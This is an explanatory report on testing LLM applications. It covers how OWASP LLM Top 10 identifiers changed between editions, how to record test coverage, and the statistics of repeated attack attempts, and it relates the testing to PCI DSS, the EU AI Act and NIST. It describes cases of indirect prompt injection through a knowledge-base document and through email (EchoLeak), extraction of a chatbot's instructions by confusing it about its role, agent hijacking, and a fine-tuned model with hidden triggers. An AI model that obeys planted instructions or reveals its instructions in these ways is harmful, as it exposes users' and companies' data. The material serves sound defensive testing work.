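An identifier also needs its edition, because OWASP numbers the entries by rank and the ranks change between editions. The 2023 codes in this table come from OWASP's version 1.1, and the 2025 codes come from its 2025 edition. Respan, Invicti and SC Media list the 2026 entries in the same order. The last two rows follow Respan's account of where OWASP moved the discontinued entries.

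| Risk, with earlier names | Version 1.1 (October 2023) | 2025 edition (November 2024) | 2026 edition (August 2026) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prompt injection | LLM01 | LLM01 | LLM01 |
| Sensitive information disclosure | LLM06 | LLM02 | LLM02 |
| Excessive agency | LLM08 | LLM06 | LLM03 |
| Supply chain | LLM05 | LLM03 | LLM04 |
| Data and model poisoning (training data poisoning in 2023) | LLM03 | LLM04 | LLM05 |
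| Unbounded consumption (model denial of service in 2023) | LLM04 | LLM10 | LLM06 |
| Misinformation (overreliance in 2023) | LLM09 | LLM09 | LLM07 |
| Hidden context exposure (system prompt leakage in 2025) | No entry | LLM07 | LLM08 |
| Vector and embedding weaknesses | No entry | LLM08 | LLM09 |
| Improper output handling (insecure output handling in 2023) | LLM02 | LLM05 | LLM10 |
| Model theft | LLM10 | Part of LLM10 | Part of LLM06 |
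| Insecure plugin design | LLM07 | Split between LLM06 and LLM03 | Split between LLM03 and LLM04 |

Only prompt injection has kept the same number in every edition. LLM06 meant sensitive information disclosure in 2023, excessive agency in the 2025 edition and unbounded consumption in 2026. Abacus Group correctly used LLM06 in 2024 for the personal data it found in call transcripts, but someone who looked up the code today without the year would think the finding was about excessive costs from unbounded consumption.

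In the worked example, "LLM02" without an edition could mean the unsafe handling of the image link (version 1.1) or the leak of the chat history (either later edition). Both readings fit the finding, so a reader could choose the wrong one without noticing.

The year in an identifier refers to the guide's edition, not the date of the test. OWASP released the 2025 edition on 18 November 2024, so a tester who used it in December 2024 should have written ":2025".

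Cobalt's report mixes editions of OWASP's list. Three of its four cases have labels ending in 2025, but Cobalt labels the other, about overloading a fraud detection application, "LLM04:2024, Model Denial of Service". OWASP's revision history shows no edition named "2024" up to then, only versions 1.0 and 1.1, both from 2023, and the 2025 edition. The label evidently refers to version 1.1, in which LLM04 was model denial of service, and Cobalt links it to OWASP's page for that version.

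A reader who follows the link can therefore work out what Cobalt meant. But if someone copied only "LLM04:2024" into a spreadsheet, a colleague might reasonably think it referred to OWASP's 2025 edition, which was released in 2024 and uses LLM04 for data and model poisoning. The client would then investigate its training data instead of limiting the number of requests. The correct label under that edition would have been LLM10:2025.

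Like Cobalt, Tagwercher Web Application Security mixes numbers from two editions in its sample report. OWASP's own 2025 edition is also inconsistent. It prints the year in the heading of every entry except LLM04, and its entry on improper output handling explains how that risk differs from "Overreliance", a name that the edition had replaced with "Misinformation".

### Retests and comparisons between years

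A retest checks whether the client has fixed a particular finding, so the finding should keep its original identifier. Suppose a tester reported LLM06:2025 in March 2026 because an agent could delete records it only needed to read. A September retest report should still use LLM06:2025, with LLM03:2026 beside it if the client wants current codes. If the old report omitted the year, a tester could look up LLM06 in the new edition and find advice on runaway costs instead.

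A person who reads the finding's title and evidence is unlikely to make that mistake. The risk is greater in ticket systems and charts that group findings by code. Imagine a company whose reports contain three LLM06 findings in 2024, three in 2025 and three in late 2026, each under the edition then in use. The first three are leaks of sensitive information, the next three are cases of excessive agency, and the last three are ways for an attacker to run up the company's costs. A chart without editions would show them as a single weakness that the company never reduced.

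Converting old codes with a table solves most of this problem, but someone still has to reread some findings. For example, an old finding about insecure plugin design could now belong under excessive agency or supply chain, depending on whether the fault lay in what the plugin could do or where it came from.

Entries can also gain or lose material while keeping their names. OWASP's 2025 entry on supply chain (LLM03:2025) includes an example in which an attacker fine-tunes (further trains) a popular model to remove its safety features and make it respond to hidden triggers, then publishes it for others to use. According to Respan, the 2026 entry on data and model poisoning (LLM05:2026) now covers this kind of misuse of fine-tuning. A conversion table would change such a finding from LLM03:2025 to LLM04:2026, the new supply chain identifier, but LLM05:2026 may now be the better choice.

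A firm that wants to compare findings from several years could classify them by its own categories, so that its counts stay comparable when OWASP changes its list. It could add OWASP identifiers only when it writes a report, so that the client still gets the shared names. Trail of Bits and NCC Group already use their own numbers and categories in their WhatsApp reports, though the reports don't give comparison between years as the reason. Alternatively, a firm could choose one OWASP edition for its statistics and relabel older findings from their evidence, which is slower but makes its figures easier for outsiders to understand.

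### Labels fixed to a test and labels chosen for a finding

Software can attach identifiers automatically. Respan's testing tool labels every confirmed finding with OWASP and ATLAS identifiers and a severity rating, and includes the prompt that worked and the model's response or recorded action. Open-source tools such as garak and promptfoo also link their attacks to OWASP entries.

A tool's developers can label each test in advance. If they label a test LLM01, every success counts as prompt injection. This makes repeated runs easy to compare, and nobody has to interpret the guide at the end of a long engagement. But the label describes the problem the test was meant to find, and the test may have found a different one.

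For example, a test document might contain a hidden instruction to search for salaries, and the assistant might obey and display a confidential file. If an employee could have got the same file by asking for it, the more serious fault is that the document search ignores permissions. A tester who investigated would report that fault first and perhaps the injection as a second finding. A tool with fixed labels would report a prompt injection, and the company might spend its time filtering out hidden instructions while anyone could still get the file by asking.

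A tool with fixed labels can also count one fault several times. If a chat window loads outside images, tests for indirect injection, data leaks and unsafe output might all succeed because of it. The tool could then report three findings under three OWASP entries, whereas a tester would probably combine them. Also, if the tool's developers switch from the 2025 codes to the 2026 codes between two runs, the results may seem to show that one weakness has replaced another.

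A tool can instead choose the identifier after an attack, for instance by having a model read the evidence. That is closer to what a tester does, but the model might give similar findings different identifiers from one run to the next. Respan doesn't say which approach its tool takes. A buyer can find out by asking whether two successful runs of the same attack can ever get different identifiers.

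Testers can avoid much of the confusion by recording both kinds of label. In the worked example, AITG-APP-02 would identify the test, and LLM01:2026, LLM10:2026 and LLM02:2026 would describe what it found. If the test had found nothing, the record would contain only AITG-APP-02, the number of attempts and the result.

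## How much does a completed checklist establish?

When a test finds nothing, the client usually sees only a short entry in the coverage table. Suppose a report on a company's document assistant contains the line "LLM01:2026, prompt injection: no findings". The tester may have spent two days planting instructions in files, emails and chat messages, or may only have typed three attacks into the chat window.

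### Four entries that look alike

A coverage table is much more useful if it keeps four results apart.

| Entry | What it means | What the tester should record | Example |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tested, no finding | Attacks by every agreed route failed | Routes, kinds of attack, number of attempts, version of the application | 200 attempts through chat and uploaded files, no success |
| Tested lightly | Some attacks failed, but the tester did less than the agreed minimum | The same details, and what the tester left out | Ten attempts through chat, none through files |
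| Not applicable | The application lacks the feature that the weakness needs | The missing feature, and how the tester confirmed its absence | Excessive agency: the configuration gives the assistant no tools |
| Not tested | Nobody knows whether the weakness exists | The reason, such as scope, access or time | Data poisoning: the client gave no access to the training data |

A checklist entry marked "not applicable" gives the client the most assurance if the label is correct, since an assistant without tools can't misuse them. But a tester who sees only the chat window often can't tell which features the application has, and may write "not applicable" where "not tested" would be accurate. In some reports, the reader has to guess an entry's status, as with the four LLM entries that Abacus Group's report left without a verdict.

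The difference between light and thorough testing is a matter of judgement, so the tester and client should agree on it before the work starts. The OWASP AI Exchange, an OWASP project that publishes guidance on AI security, advises testers to define minimum coverage in advance. For agents, this means stating which layers they will test, how deeply, and with how many attack inputs. For applications that search documents, it means stating which document sources, search settings and permission boundaries they will cover. A minimum for indirect prompt injection might be three routes into the model, five kinds of attack on each route, and 20 attempts at each kind, for a total of 300 attempts. If the tester reaches only two of the routes, the tester marks the checklist entry "tested lightly". Without an agreed minimum, a tester who runs short of time may be tempted to treat whatever was done as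 enough.

The project also tells testers to report untested categories explicitly, because "coverage gaps are findings". Clients will then see the gaps, but counting them as findings could confuse a firm's statistics. Nobody knows whether an untested route is weak, so it has no severity and a client can't fix it. Testers could list the most important gaps beside the findings without rating or counting them. Even a bare list of what a test covers helps. Synack gave buyers more information when it named eight entries than it did with its later, vaguer wording.

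### A clean result from the wrong place

An honest report of "no finding" can still mislead if the tester missed an attack route. *Attack surfaces and the checkpoint flow* (Bahmad, 2026) gives an invented example. A team builds a support bot that looks up answers in a knowledge base. The team attacks the chat input thoroughly, scans the bot's answers for passwords and personal data, and finds no problems. After launch, someone with permission to edit the knowledge base adds a document containing a hidden instruction to reveal sensitive identifiers. When a user asks an ordinary question, the bot retrieves the document and the model follows the instruction.

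The team had tested what users typed and what the bot answered, but not what the bot retrieved in between. Its coverage table could truthfully have listed prompt injection as "tested, no finding". Separate lines for direct and indirect injection would have shown that the indirect kind hadn't been tested.

Bahmad thinks red teams skip this middle layer more than any other, though he gives no figures. EchoLeak, a flaw that Microsoft disclosed in its Copilot assistant in June 2025, shows that attacks by this route are possible. It let an attacker steal data by emailing a victim hidden instructions, and the victim didn't have to click anything.

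A tester who does try the route can still misread a failure. If a planted document has no effect, the model may have resisted the instruction, or the search may never have retrieved the document. The OWASP AI Exchange therefore recommends putting the document through the application's real intake process and confirming that a search returns it before testing whether the model obeys. It also advises placing attacks in documents that rank low in the search, because applications sometimes retrieve unexpected passages. The checklist entry should be "not tested" until the tester has confirmed that the model received the text.

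### Why "no finding" is weaker for an LLM

NVISO argued in March 2026 that security testing developed around deterministic software, which gives the same output for the same input. If a shop's discount function should return 10 for a price of 100, a tester can check that it does. But a request to summarise meeting notes has no single correct answer. The model might produce three bullet points on one run and two paragraphs on the next, and both could be fine.

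A clean result doesn't rule out a successful attack, because the same attack may fail now and succeed in an hour, and there are far too many possible attacks for anyone to try them all. In NVISO's example of the second problem, a team had told its chatbot not to reveal its instructions and had tested it against known attacks. Two days after launch, a user got the instructions out with a variation on a familiar trick, confusing the model about its role. Running each of the old tests a hundred times might not have helped, because none of them contained that variation.

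NVISO also cites HackerOne's figure that valid prompt-injection reports on bug bounty platforms rose by 540% in 2025. People are clearly finding many of these weaknesses, but the number of reports would also rise if more companies invited them. The figure doesn't show how many of the affected applications had passed a security test.

Conventional tests can miss things too, and no tester tries every input to a large web application. But when ordinary software applies a fixed rule, one successful check usually shows how the rule will treat that input each time. NVISO points out that much of the software around a model still works this way, including login checks, rate limits and many filters.

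Suppose an agent can issue refunds, and a tester wants to know whether a customer could get a refund on someone else's order. Sending 200 prompts that ask the agent for such a refund would give only statistical evidence. The tester can also send the forbidden request straight to the refund service, as the OWASP AI Exchange recommends for checks on tool calls. If the service refuses because the order belongs to another customer, it should refuse the same request from the agent, as long as the agent acts with the customer's permissions. If the only safeguard is a sentence in the model's instructions, the tester has found a weakness even if none of the 200 prompts worked.

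### What fifty failed attempts show

Where the outcome depends on the model, the number of attempts strongly affects whether a tester finds a weakness. Suppose an attack succeeds in 2% of attempts. The probability that 50 independent attempts all fail is 0.98^50, or about 0.36, so more than a third of testers who made 50 attempts would record "no finding" for a weakness that exists. With 200 attempts, the probability of at least one success is 1 − 0.98^200, or about 0.98.

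A success rate of 2% is realistic. CAISI, the US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation, helped analyse a public competition in which more than 400 people made over 250,000 attempts to hijack agents built on 13 leading models. Between 0.5% and 8.5% of attempts succeeded, depending on the model. These are averages over many attacks, some of which will have worked far more often than others.

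In a real engagement the tester doesn't know the true rate, but can work backwards from the failures. After 50 failures, the tester looks for the success rate p at which 50 failures in a row would happen only 5% of the time:

(1 − p)^50 = 0.05, so p ≈ 0.058

If an attack fails in all 50 attempts, the 95% upper bound on its success rate is about 6%. Any higher rate would have produced at least one success in 50 attempts more than 95% of the time. For more than about 30 attempts, dividing three by the number of attempts gives nearly the same bound.

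| Attempts, all failed | Probability of this if the true rate is 2% | 95% upper bound on the rate |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 98% | 95% |
| 10 | 82% | 26% |
| 50 | 36% | 6% |
| 150 | 5% | 2% |
| 200 | 2% | 1.5% |

Whether a bound on an attack's success rate is low enough depends on the harm the attack could do and how often an attacker can try it. An attack that works 1% of the time would, more often than not, fail every attempt in a 50-attempt test, but an attacker who emailed it to 500 employees would almost certainly succeed at least once. The OWASP AI Exchange warns against dismissing rare but serious outcomes just because testers seldom saw them.

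The same arithmetic applies to retests. Suppose an attack worked once in 50 attempts before a repair and never in 50 attempts afterwards. If the success rate were still 2%, all 50 later attempts would fail 36% of the time, so the retest is weak evidence for closing the finding. This is why it helps to follow the OWASP AI Exchange's advice to report how often an attack worked instead of a single pass or fail. A tester who knows that the original rate was about 2% can plan a retest of 150 or 200 attempts.

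### When the calculation fails

The calculation assumes that the attempts are independent and that the prompts are representative of what an attacker would send. Testers often violate both assumptions.

Running one prompt fifty times provides evidence only about that prompt. If the developers have set the model to give its most likely answer every time, the runs may be nearly identical and provide little more evidence than a single run. Fifty rewordings of one attack may all fail because a single filter blocks them. Earlier attempts in a conversation also affect later ones, because they remain part of the model's input.

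Getting a representative set of prompts is harder still, because attackers don't pick prompts at random but adjust them according to what works. CAISI concluded from its experiments on hijacking agents that tests need to adapt too, since new attacks can reveal weaknesses in a system that resists old ones. The 6% bound therefore applies only to the kinds of prompts the tester sent, and an attacker may send a different kind.

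The choice of prompts can greatly affect whether a tester finds a weakness. Suppose there are ten kinds of attack, one of which works 30% of the time while the other nine never work. A tester who picks one kind at random and tries it 50 times has about a 10% chance of finding the weakness. A tester who divides the 50 attempts equally among the ten kinds has an 83% chance (1 − 0.7^5). Written tests such as AITG-APP-01 help because they make the tester try several kinds of attack.

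There is some evidence that real attacks differ in this way. Weights & Biases' *US AISI's findings on agent hijacking evaluations*, a summary by a company that makes tools for AI developers, reports that average success in the US government's experiments rose from 57% to 80% when testers repeated the attacks. If every attack had an independent 57% chance of working on each attempt, about 99% would have succeeded at least once in five attempts. If the testers made that many, some attacks must have been much less likely to work than others. Repeating the attacks found successes that a single attempt missed, but it would not have made every attack succeed.

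A bound such as "below 6%" can sound more precise than the evidence allows. A tester who quotes one should also state the kinds of attack, routes and model version tested, and the number of separate conversations.

### How instructions change the results of automated attacks

The wording of a checklist may also affect what people find with it. The most detailed evidence comes from *On the Framing Effect of AI Red-Teaming Instructions* (Feffer, Qian and colleagues, 2026), but its experiment used automated attackers that sought harmful output. It included no human testers or security guides.

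Feffer and colleagues reviewed 228 earlier red-teaming exercises and methods, 190 of them automated. The instructions differed in 13 respects. They ranged in length from a single line to several hundred words, and some never defined harm while others had a detailed taxonomy of it.

For the experiment, the researchers took five sets of instructions that organisations such as Anthropic and Meta had written for human red teamers. A language model rewrote each set for three areas of harm (physical, psychological and harm to autonomy) at three levels of detail, which produced 45 instruction sets. The broadest named only the area, such as physical harm, while the most specific named a particular harm, such as directions for making the poison ricin.

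An attacking model wrote 100 prompts from each set, and a standard automated method refined them. The researchers sent the prompts to five target models in 22,500 attacks, 20,812 of which gave usable results. Another model judged whether each response was harmful.

| Property of the instructions | Share of attacks that succeeded |
|---|---|
| Granularity | Broad 18.3%, intermediate 16.1%, specific 17.3% |
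| Length | Short 18.0%, medium 14.9%, long 19.2% |
| Examples | Without 14.4%, with 21.7% |
| Explicit definitions of harm | Without 18.7%, with 15.1% |

Examples made the largest difference, raising the success rate by about half. The granularity of the instructions had a small effect overall, which varied by area of harm. For physical harm and harm to autonomy, the success rate fell steadily as the instructions became more specific. For psychological harm, the most specific instructions had the highest success rate and the intermediate ones had the lowest.

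The researchers deliberately varied the area of harm and the granularity, but the examples and definitions came with the five original documents. Those documents differ in many other ways, which could explain part of these differences. The researchers didn't experimentally vary the length of the instructions either.

Feffer and colleagues also repeated the work with an unnamed frontier model. When they analysed it alone as a target, length had no clear effect, although it had been the strongest predictor for the other models. When the frontier model wrote the attacks, examples and definitions had statistically clear effects only after the researchers stopped accounting for other differences between the five documents. The finding that instructions matter is therefore more reliable than any one figure in the table.

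Feffer and colleagues suggest that a formal definition of harm may trigger a model's refusals. Hired testers don't have that problem, so this doesn't show that OWASP's definitions make them less effective. The effect of examples is more likely to carry over to human testers, since people also imitate them, but examples could narrow a tester's choice of attacks as well as improve it.

Their argument about coverage applies to guides more directly. An exercise can't show that a harm is absent if testers weren't told to look for it. The researchers want reports to disclose the instructions along with the results. In an engagement, that would mean the tester names the guide's edition and gives the client the version of any in-house checklist they used, or at least describes it.

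### The nearest experiment on following a standard

No known experiment has compared testers who follow an LLM testing guide with testers who don't. The nearest comparison is in *Do I really need all this work to find vulnerabilities?* (Elder, Zahan and colleagues, 2022), which tested a conventional web application. The application was OpenMRS, an open-source medical records system with almost four million lines of code.

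For the systematic tests, students and researchers wrote test cases from OWASP's Application Security Verification Standard, a list of security requirements. In one test case, an administrator tries to create an account with the password "Passw0rd", which the application should reject because it is too common. The researchers set aside 44 requirements as not applicable. Their final 131 test cases covered 63 of the remaining 87, leaving 24 applicable requirements untested. Two people ran each test, and a third settled any disagreement.

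For the exploratory tests, 62 students each spent three hours looking for vulnerabilities in whatever way they liked. They recorded their sessions on video, and the researchers checked their reports and removed duplicates. The researchers also ran automated scanners.

| Result | Systematic | Exploratory |
|---|---|---|
| Distinct vulnerabilities | 37 | 185 |
| More severe vulnerabilities | 32 | 165 |
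| Vulnerabilities no other technique found | 11 | 157 |
| Categories of OWASP's web Top 10 with a vulnerability | 9 | 7 |
| Average vulnerabilities found per hour | 0.69 | 2.22 |

The hourly rates are a better comparison than the totals, because the students spent 186 hours on exploration. The rates come from 12 student teams for each technique, and the difference between the techniques is far too large to be due to chance.

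The systematic tests found vulnerabilities in nine categories and exploration found them in seven, but both extra categories come from a single vulnerability that the researchers filed under two headings. The 11 vulnerabilities that only the systematic tests found are better evidence of their value. Systematic testing also did relatively well on login and identity faults, finding 13 while exploration found 10. By contrast, 119 of the 185 vulnerabilities from exploration were injection flaws, many of one type that students found quickly.

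The study favoured exploratory testing in several ways. The students explored at the end of the course, when they knew the application and had learned about security. For the systematic tests, they had to write the test cases as well as run them, and the hourly rate probably includes the time spent writing. Someone using the OWASP AI Testing Guide would start with tests that are already written.

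The earlier study by Austin and colleagues, which Elder and colleagues were replicating, had the opposite result. On three other medical records systems, systematic tests found 136 vulnerabilities and exploration found only 13. Systematic testing also found more vulnerabilities per hour on all three systems. However, 99 of its 136 vulnerabilities concerned security logging, as did 58 of the 137 test cases. Testers who follow a checklist find a lot of whatever it covers most. The study also had few explorers, with six people on one system and one on each of the others.

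The result most likely to hold for LLM applications is that exploration and following a standard each find things the other misses. Neither study shows that one approach is always better. Both used conventional applications, where a test that fails once usually fails again. Most of the students in the newer study had little security experience when the course began, and the standard they used doesn't cover prompt injection.

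### Dividing the hours of an engagement

Checklists reduce omissions, which is why the testers whom Happe and Cito interviewed used them as quality control. A client can also compare results from two testers who run the same written tests, as long as both make a similar number of attempts.

A checklist helps new testers by giving them somewhere to start. In Elder and colleagues' study, six of the 12 student teams whose comments were analysed mentioned expertise when discussing exploratory testing, while only one mentioned it for systematic testing. But the students found more vulnerabilities per hour by exploring, so a firm shouldn't restrict its junior staff to a script.

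The case for exploration is that a guide's authors have never seen the client's application. Even the OWASP AI Exchange, which sets out a nine-step procedure for prompt injection, tells testers to tailor the attacks and calls this a creative process that requires understanding the system. In its example of a car dealership's chatbot, an unacceptable output might be a quoted price. Exploration also lets the tester use a partial success, such as an unusually detailed refusal, to plan the next attack.

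For a five-day engagement of 40 hours, a reasonable plan might be:

| Hours | Work |
|---|---|
| 4 | Map the inputs and actions, agree minimum coverage, and mark entries that don't apply |
| 8 | Make a short pass through every applicable entry, by each route into the model |
| 15 | Explore the routes that could do the most harm, including combinations of faults |
| 4 | Repeat the most important attacks to estimate how often they work |
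| 3 | Compare the work with the guide and fill gaps |
| 6 | Write the report |

No study has tested this division. *The Industrial Age of Hacking* (2020) found evidence that a breadth-first approach made teams of vulnerability hunters more effective, which gives some support for doing the short pass first. A penetration test often has only one or two testers, so the benefit may be smaller. With a broad first pass, the tester at least sees the whole application before choosing what to test in depth.

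Repeating a test needn't take much of the tester's time. At 20 seconds per attempt, a script can make 200 attempts in a little over an hour while the tester explores something else. The tester still has to choose varied prompts, check that the script recognises a success, and agree with the client on the cost and the load on the system.

The balance between written tests and exploration should depend on the job. Written tests suit a standard chatbot that answers questions from manuals, while an agent with unusual powers warrants more exploration. If exploration turns up something serious on day three, following it may well be the right decision, even if that leaves no time for other checklist entries. The tester should then mark those entries "not tested" and tell the client how many more hours they would take.

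## Why do clients and auditors ask for references to guides?

A client may have to show the test results to people who decide whether to buy, insure or approve the application. Few of them can judge an attack on an LLM from the prompts alone, so a reference to a guide gives them a name they can recognise and look up. Engineers don't need an OWASP identifier to repair a finding, only the attack, the evidence and a workable fix.

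### Readers outside the engineering team

A company choosing between five chatbot suppliers may ask its security team to read a test report on each. If all the reports use OWASP's entries, the team can compare what each testing firm found under prompt injection and notice if one report doesn't cover it. TrustAtlas, a website that scores AI vendors on eight kinds of risk, maps OWASP's list to its own scores to put them in "the language your security team and your auditors already speak". It says that the mapping is interpretive and that OWASP hasn't formally adopted it. Another site could map the same list differently, so two assessments that use the same OWASP labels may not be equivalent.

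The supplier's existing customers usually see only a summary, because the full report describes weaknesses that could affect all of them. If the summary names a guide, they get some idea of which kinds of attack the testers considered.

Auditors check whether a company follows its own policies and any standard it has adopted. If the policy promises a yearly test by a recognised method, the auditor can quickly see from a guide's name which method the company claims to have used. Respan writes that auditors and large buyers treat OWASP's material as a baseline, and Redfox Security says which edition auditors expect. Both companies sell testing or testing tools, so auditors' own accounts would be better evidence.

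Evidence about insurers is weaker still. GLACIS (2026), an AI security vendor, says that insurers' questionnaires map to OWASP's ten categories. If they do, a company with OWASP labels on its findings could fill in the questionnaires faster, but confirming the mapping would require reading them.

A regulator may read a test report after something has gone wrong. The company would then want to show that it had looked for well-known weaknesses, and labels make that easier. NVISO says that aligning security tests with laws and voluntary frameworks is increasingly part of due diligence, the care a company is expected to take.

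### The payment card rule

The clearest requirement to use a recognised method was written for conventional systems. The PCI Security Standards Council's *Payment Card Industry Data Security Standard* (2024), or PCI DSS, covers companies that handle payment card data. Requirement 11.4.1 requires them to define, document and use a testing method that includes "industry-accepted penetration testing approaches". The accompanying guidance lists OSSTMM, a general manual for security testing, and OWASP's penetration testing programs as examples.

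The client must have a documented testing method that contains every required element, so it has a practical reason to ask a testing firm for an OWASP reference. An assessor checks the method by reading the document and interviewing staff. For the internal and external tests, the assessor also examines the scope of work and the latest results.

Naming OWASP meets only one of PCI DSS's requirements for a testing method. The method must also include testing from inside and outside the network, for example, and application tests must look for at least the vulnerabilities that PCI DSS lists. The company must fix exploitable weaknesses according to their risk, retest to verify the fixes, and keep the results for at least 12 months. Synack's *PCI DSS Penetration Testing Requirements* likewise treats method, scope, the testers' qualifications and retesting as factors in whether a test will satisfy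 an assessor.

Secondary accounts can mislead clients about which methods the rule names. Affordable Pentesting's *PCI DSS Penetration Testing Requirements (v4.0)* (2026) gives NIST SP 800-115, a US government guide to security testing, as its example of an accepted approach. The guidance in version 4.0.1 gives two examples, neither of which is NIST SP 800-115, but it doesn't rule out other approaches.

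The PCI Security Standards Council has published AI principles that leave the existing rules in force. An AI system within the scope of PCI DSS must meet its requirements. Companies should validate the system before and throughout deployment, keeping in mind the requirements on secure software and testing. The principles mention prompt injection and data poisoning but name no guide for testing an LLM.

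A client with an assistant in its payment systems therefore has to choose a guide for the LLM part of the test. The OWASP Top 10 for LLM Applications has no test steps, so it is a poor fit for a rule about method. The AI Testing Guide fits better, but OWASP still classes it as an incubator project, so an assessor could reasonably question whether the industry has accepted it yet.

### What the AI rules ask for

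Article 15 of the EU AI Act applies to high-risk AI systems, such as some of those used in education, employment and critical infrastructure. It could cover an LLM that ranks job applicants, but normally not a chatbot that answers questions about a dishwasher. The *Article 15* page on artificialintelligenceact.eu, which reproduces the text, lists starting dates of 2 December 2027 for systems in the Act's Annex III and 2 August 2028 for those in Annex I. NVISO's article from March 2026 still gives August 2026 for the Annex III systems, so older sales material may give clients the wrong deadline.

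Article 15 of the EU AI Act requires high-risk AI systems to have an "appropriate level" of cybersecurity and to resist outsiders who try to change how they behave. Where appropriate, protective measures must address poisoned training data, poisoned pre-trained components, inputs designed to make the model err, attacks on confidentiality, and flaws in the model. The article does not mention penetration testing or any testing guide. It tells the European Commission to encourage benchmarks and measurement methods, but that provision mentions accuracy and robustness, not cybersecurity. *Robustness and Cybersecurity in the EU Artificial Intelligence Act* (Nolte, Rateike and Finck, 2025) identifies legal challenges and shortcomings in these provisions.

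A test report can still help a company show that it complies. *Article 15*, a page from the German research institute Fraunhofer FOKUS, lists recorded robustness test reports and cybersecurity testing among the ways to demonstrate compliance. An OWASP identifier in such a report could help a reader find the tests of manipulated input, but the evidence would come from the tests.

GLACIS goes further and says the Act's technical documentation requirements "map directly" to OWASP's categories, which is too strong for at least Article 15. That article's list of attacks overlaps with OWASP's entries on poisoning and prompt injection but has no item for excessive agency or unbounded consumption.

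In the United States, NIST's *Artificial Intelligence Risk Management Framework (AI RMF 1.0)* (2023) is voluntary, and a revision is in progress. Its companion profile for generative AI, AI 600-1, suggests red teaming to assess resilience against prompt injection, data poisoning and several other attacks. The profile doesn't specify which guide to use, and its link to OWASP's LLM list appears in a passage about reporting incidents.

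The profile also suggests documenting the instructions given to red teamers, and Feffer and colleagues want reports to disclose them. A firm could do this by naming the edition of the guide its testers followed or by supplying its in-house checklist. This is a better reason to cite a guide than brand recognition, but it applies only if the testers used the guide as their instructions.

NIST does refer readers to outside documents elsewhere. Its draft cybersecurity profile for AI gives examples of useful references, including a threat report from the EU's cybersecurity agency and a security framework from the software company Databricks, according to Inside Privacy. A company can consult these without having to test against them.

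ISO/IEC 42001 is an international standard for managing AI. ai-era.pages.dev's *NIST AI Risk Management Framework (AI RMF)* calls it the "certifiable complement" to NIST's framework, meaning an outside body can certify a company against it. The certificate covers how the company governs its AI systems and doesn't show that any particular application withstood an attack. The company has to document how it verifies its systems, but it chooses the tests itself.

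SOC 2 is an accountant's report on a service company's controls. Many buyers request it before they trust the company with data. Affordable Pentesting notes that, unlike PCI DSS, SOC 2 doesn't explicitly require penetration testing. Jannawar argues that SOC 2 has no control for prompt injection and that ISO 27001, the general standard for managing information security, has nothing on poisoned context. An auditor can still ask about an attack that a general standard doesn't mention, because the company's own risk assessment may include it. But the auditor has no ready-made LLM items to check, which may be why companies use OWASP's items.

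| Rule | Whom it concerns | Names an LLM testing guide? | Asks for a recognised testing method? |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act, Article 15 | Mainly providers of high-risk AI systems | No | No |
| NIST AI RMF and AI 600-1 | Anyone who adopts them | No, only a background link to OWASP's list | No, but AI 600-1 suggests red teaming |
| ISO/IEC 42001 | Organisations that manage AI and may seek certification | No | No, the company chooses |
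| SOC 2 | Service companies whose customers want a report | No | No |
| PCI DSS | Companies that handle card data | No | Yes, with OWASP as one example |

Clients can have good reasons to request an OWASP reference, but the AI Act does not require one. The current versions of ISO/IEC 42001 and PCI DSS do not mention the AI Testing Guide, but this is weak evidence against the guide because they were published before it appeared in November 2025.

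### Letters, summaries and scorecards

Clients seldom want to give outsiders the full report, so testing firms also write shorter documents, such as attestation letters. An attestation letter is typically a page or two on the firm's letterhead. It confirms that the firm tested a named application between certain dates and briefly describes the scope and method, but leaves out the details of the findings.

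These letters are so short that the guide's name may be most of what a reader learns about the work. Suppose a firm writes that it tested a document assistant for five days "in accordance with the OWASP Top 10 for LLM Applications". A buyer can't tell from this whether the firm planted instructions in documents, how many attempts it made, or whether the client fixed anything. Companies often keep such letters with their other security documents on a trust page and release them only on request. No public letter about an LLM application is known, so it is hard to say how much detail real ones contain.

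The word "attestation" can also make a letter sound more formal than it is. AI 600-1 suggests that companies use reports prepared under the American accounting profession's attestation standards to learn about their AI suppliers. An accountant who prepares such a report has to follow those standards, but a penetration tester may use the word in a letter without following them.

A summary for customers can explain much more, as NCC Group's public report on Google's system does. A PCI DSS rule for service providers whose customers share infrastructure offers a useful minimum for such summaries. The provider must either let customers run their own tests or give them evidence of its external testing. It can remove sensitive details, but the evidence must show that the testing met the requirements, including fixing weaknesses and retesting, so a letter with only a date and a guide's name would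 not be enough.

Scorecards reduce the result further, to a grade for each OWASP entry. ai-blackteam, an automated attack tool, gives a model a low score when most attacks succeed. It grades an entry "fail" when the score is below 30% and "partial" from 30% to 59%. "N/A" means that the tool ran no attacks for that entry, but a reader could easily think the weakness doesn't apply.

The score depends on which attacks the tester includes. Suppose a tester runs ten attacks under LLM01 and the application blocks five of them, for a score of 50%. The tester then adds ten old attacks that the application easily blocks. The score rises to 75%, above the "partial" band, although the same five attacks still work. A buyer who sees only the grades would wrongly think the application had become safer.

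PromptArmor, which assesses AI vendors for buyers, advertises "10 / 10" OWASP categories covered. The number describes the breadth of the assessment, not how well any vendor did. Part of the work is reviewing safeguards, such as a vendor's limits on the number of requests, so full coverage doesn't necessarily mean that anyone attacked the product in all ten categories.

### Why ten passes are not conformity

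OWASP's *AI Red Teaming* page describes the LLM Top 10 project as "focused on identifying, documenting, and raising awareness" of critical risks. The list names risks, such as prompt injection, but doesn't set a level of security that an application can reach. To judge conformity, a tester needs a requirement to check, such as "the refund service rejects requests for another customer's order".

OWASP also publishes verification standards, which are closer to what a client who wants a "pass" may need. For web applications, according to Respan, the Top 10 lists risks to be aware of, while the Application Security Verification Standard lists controls to verify. NVISO's series refers to a similar standard for AI, the AI Security Verification Standard. A firm could report which of the AI standard's requirements an application met, but this would assure the client only of what those requirements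 cover. OWASP's lists also would not give a company the legal presumption of conformity that the AI Act attaches to harmonised European standards.

The PCI Security Standards Council says in its guidance that a penetration test can't be classed as a pass or a fail, and that the best outcome is a list of weaknesses the company didn't know about. According to the Council, a test without findings usually reflects badly on the tester. That judgment is too harsh for a retest or a test of a very simple chatbot. But the best possible result on a scorecard is ten passes, so a client who buys a test for the scorecard may be pleased with a result that should raise questions about the tester.

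### What buyers ask suppliers

Some procurement questionnaires cover testing in general terms. The Cloud Security Alliance advises buyers to ask whether a supplier's product has undergone security testing specific to LLMs. A supplier could answer "yes" after a three-week engagement or an afternoon with an automated tool. FS-ISAC, through which financial firms share information about cyber threats, offers a customisable questionnaire for suppliers of generative AI. Its seven areas are based on a buyer's concerns, such as information security, data privacy and legal compliance, rather than on OWASP's ten entries.

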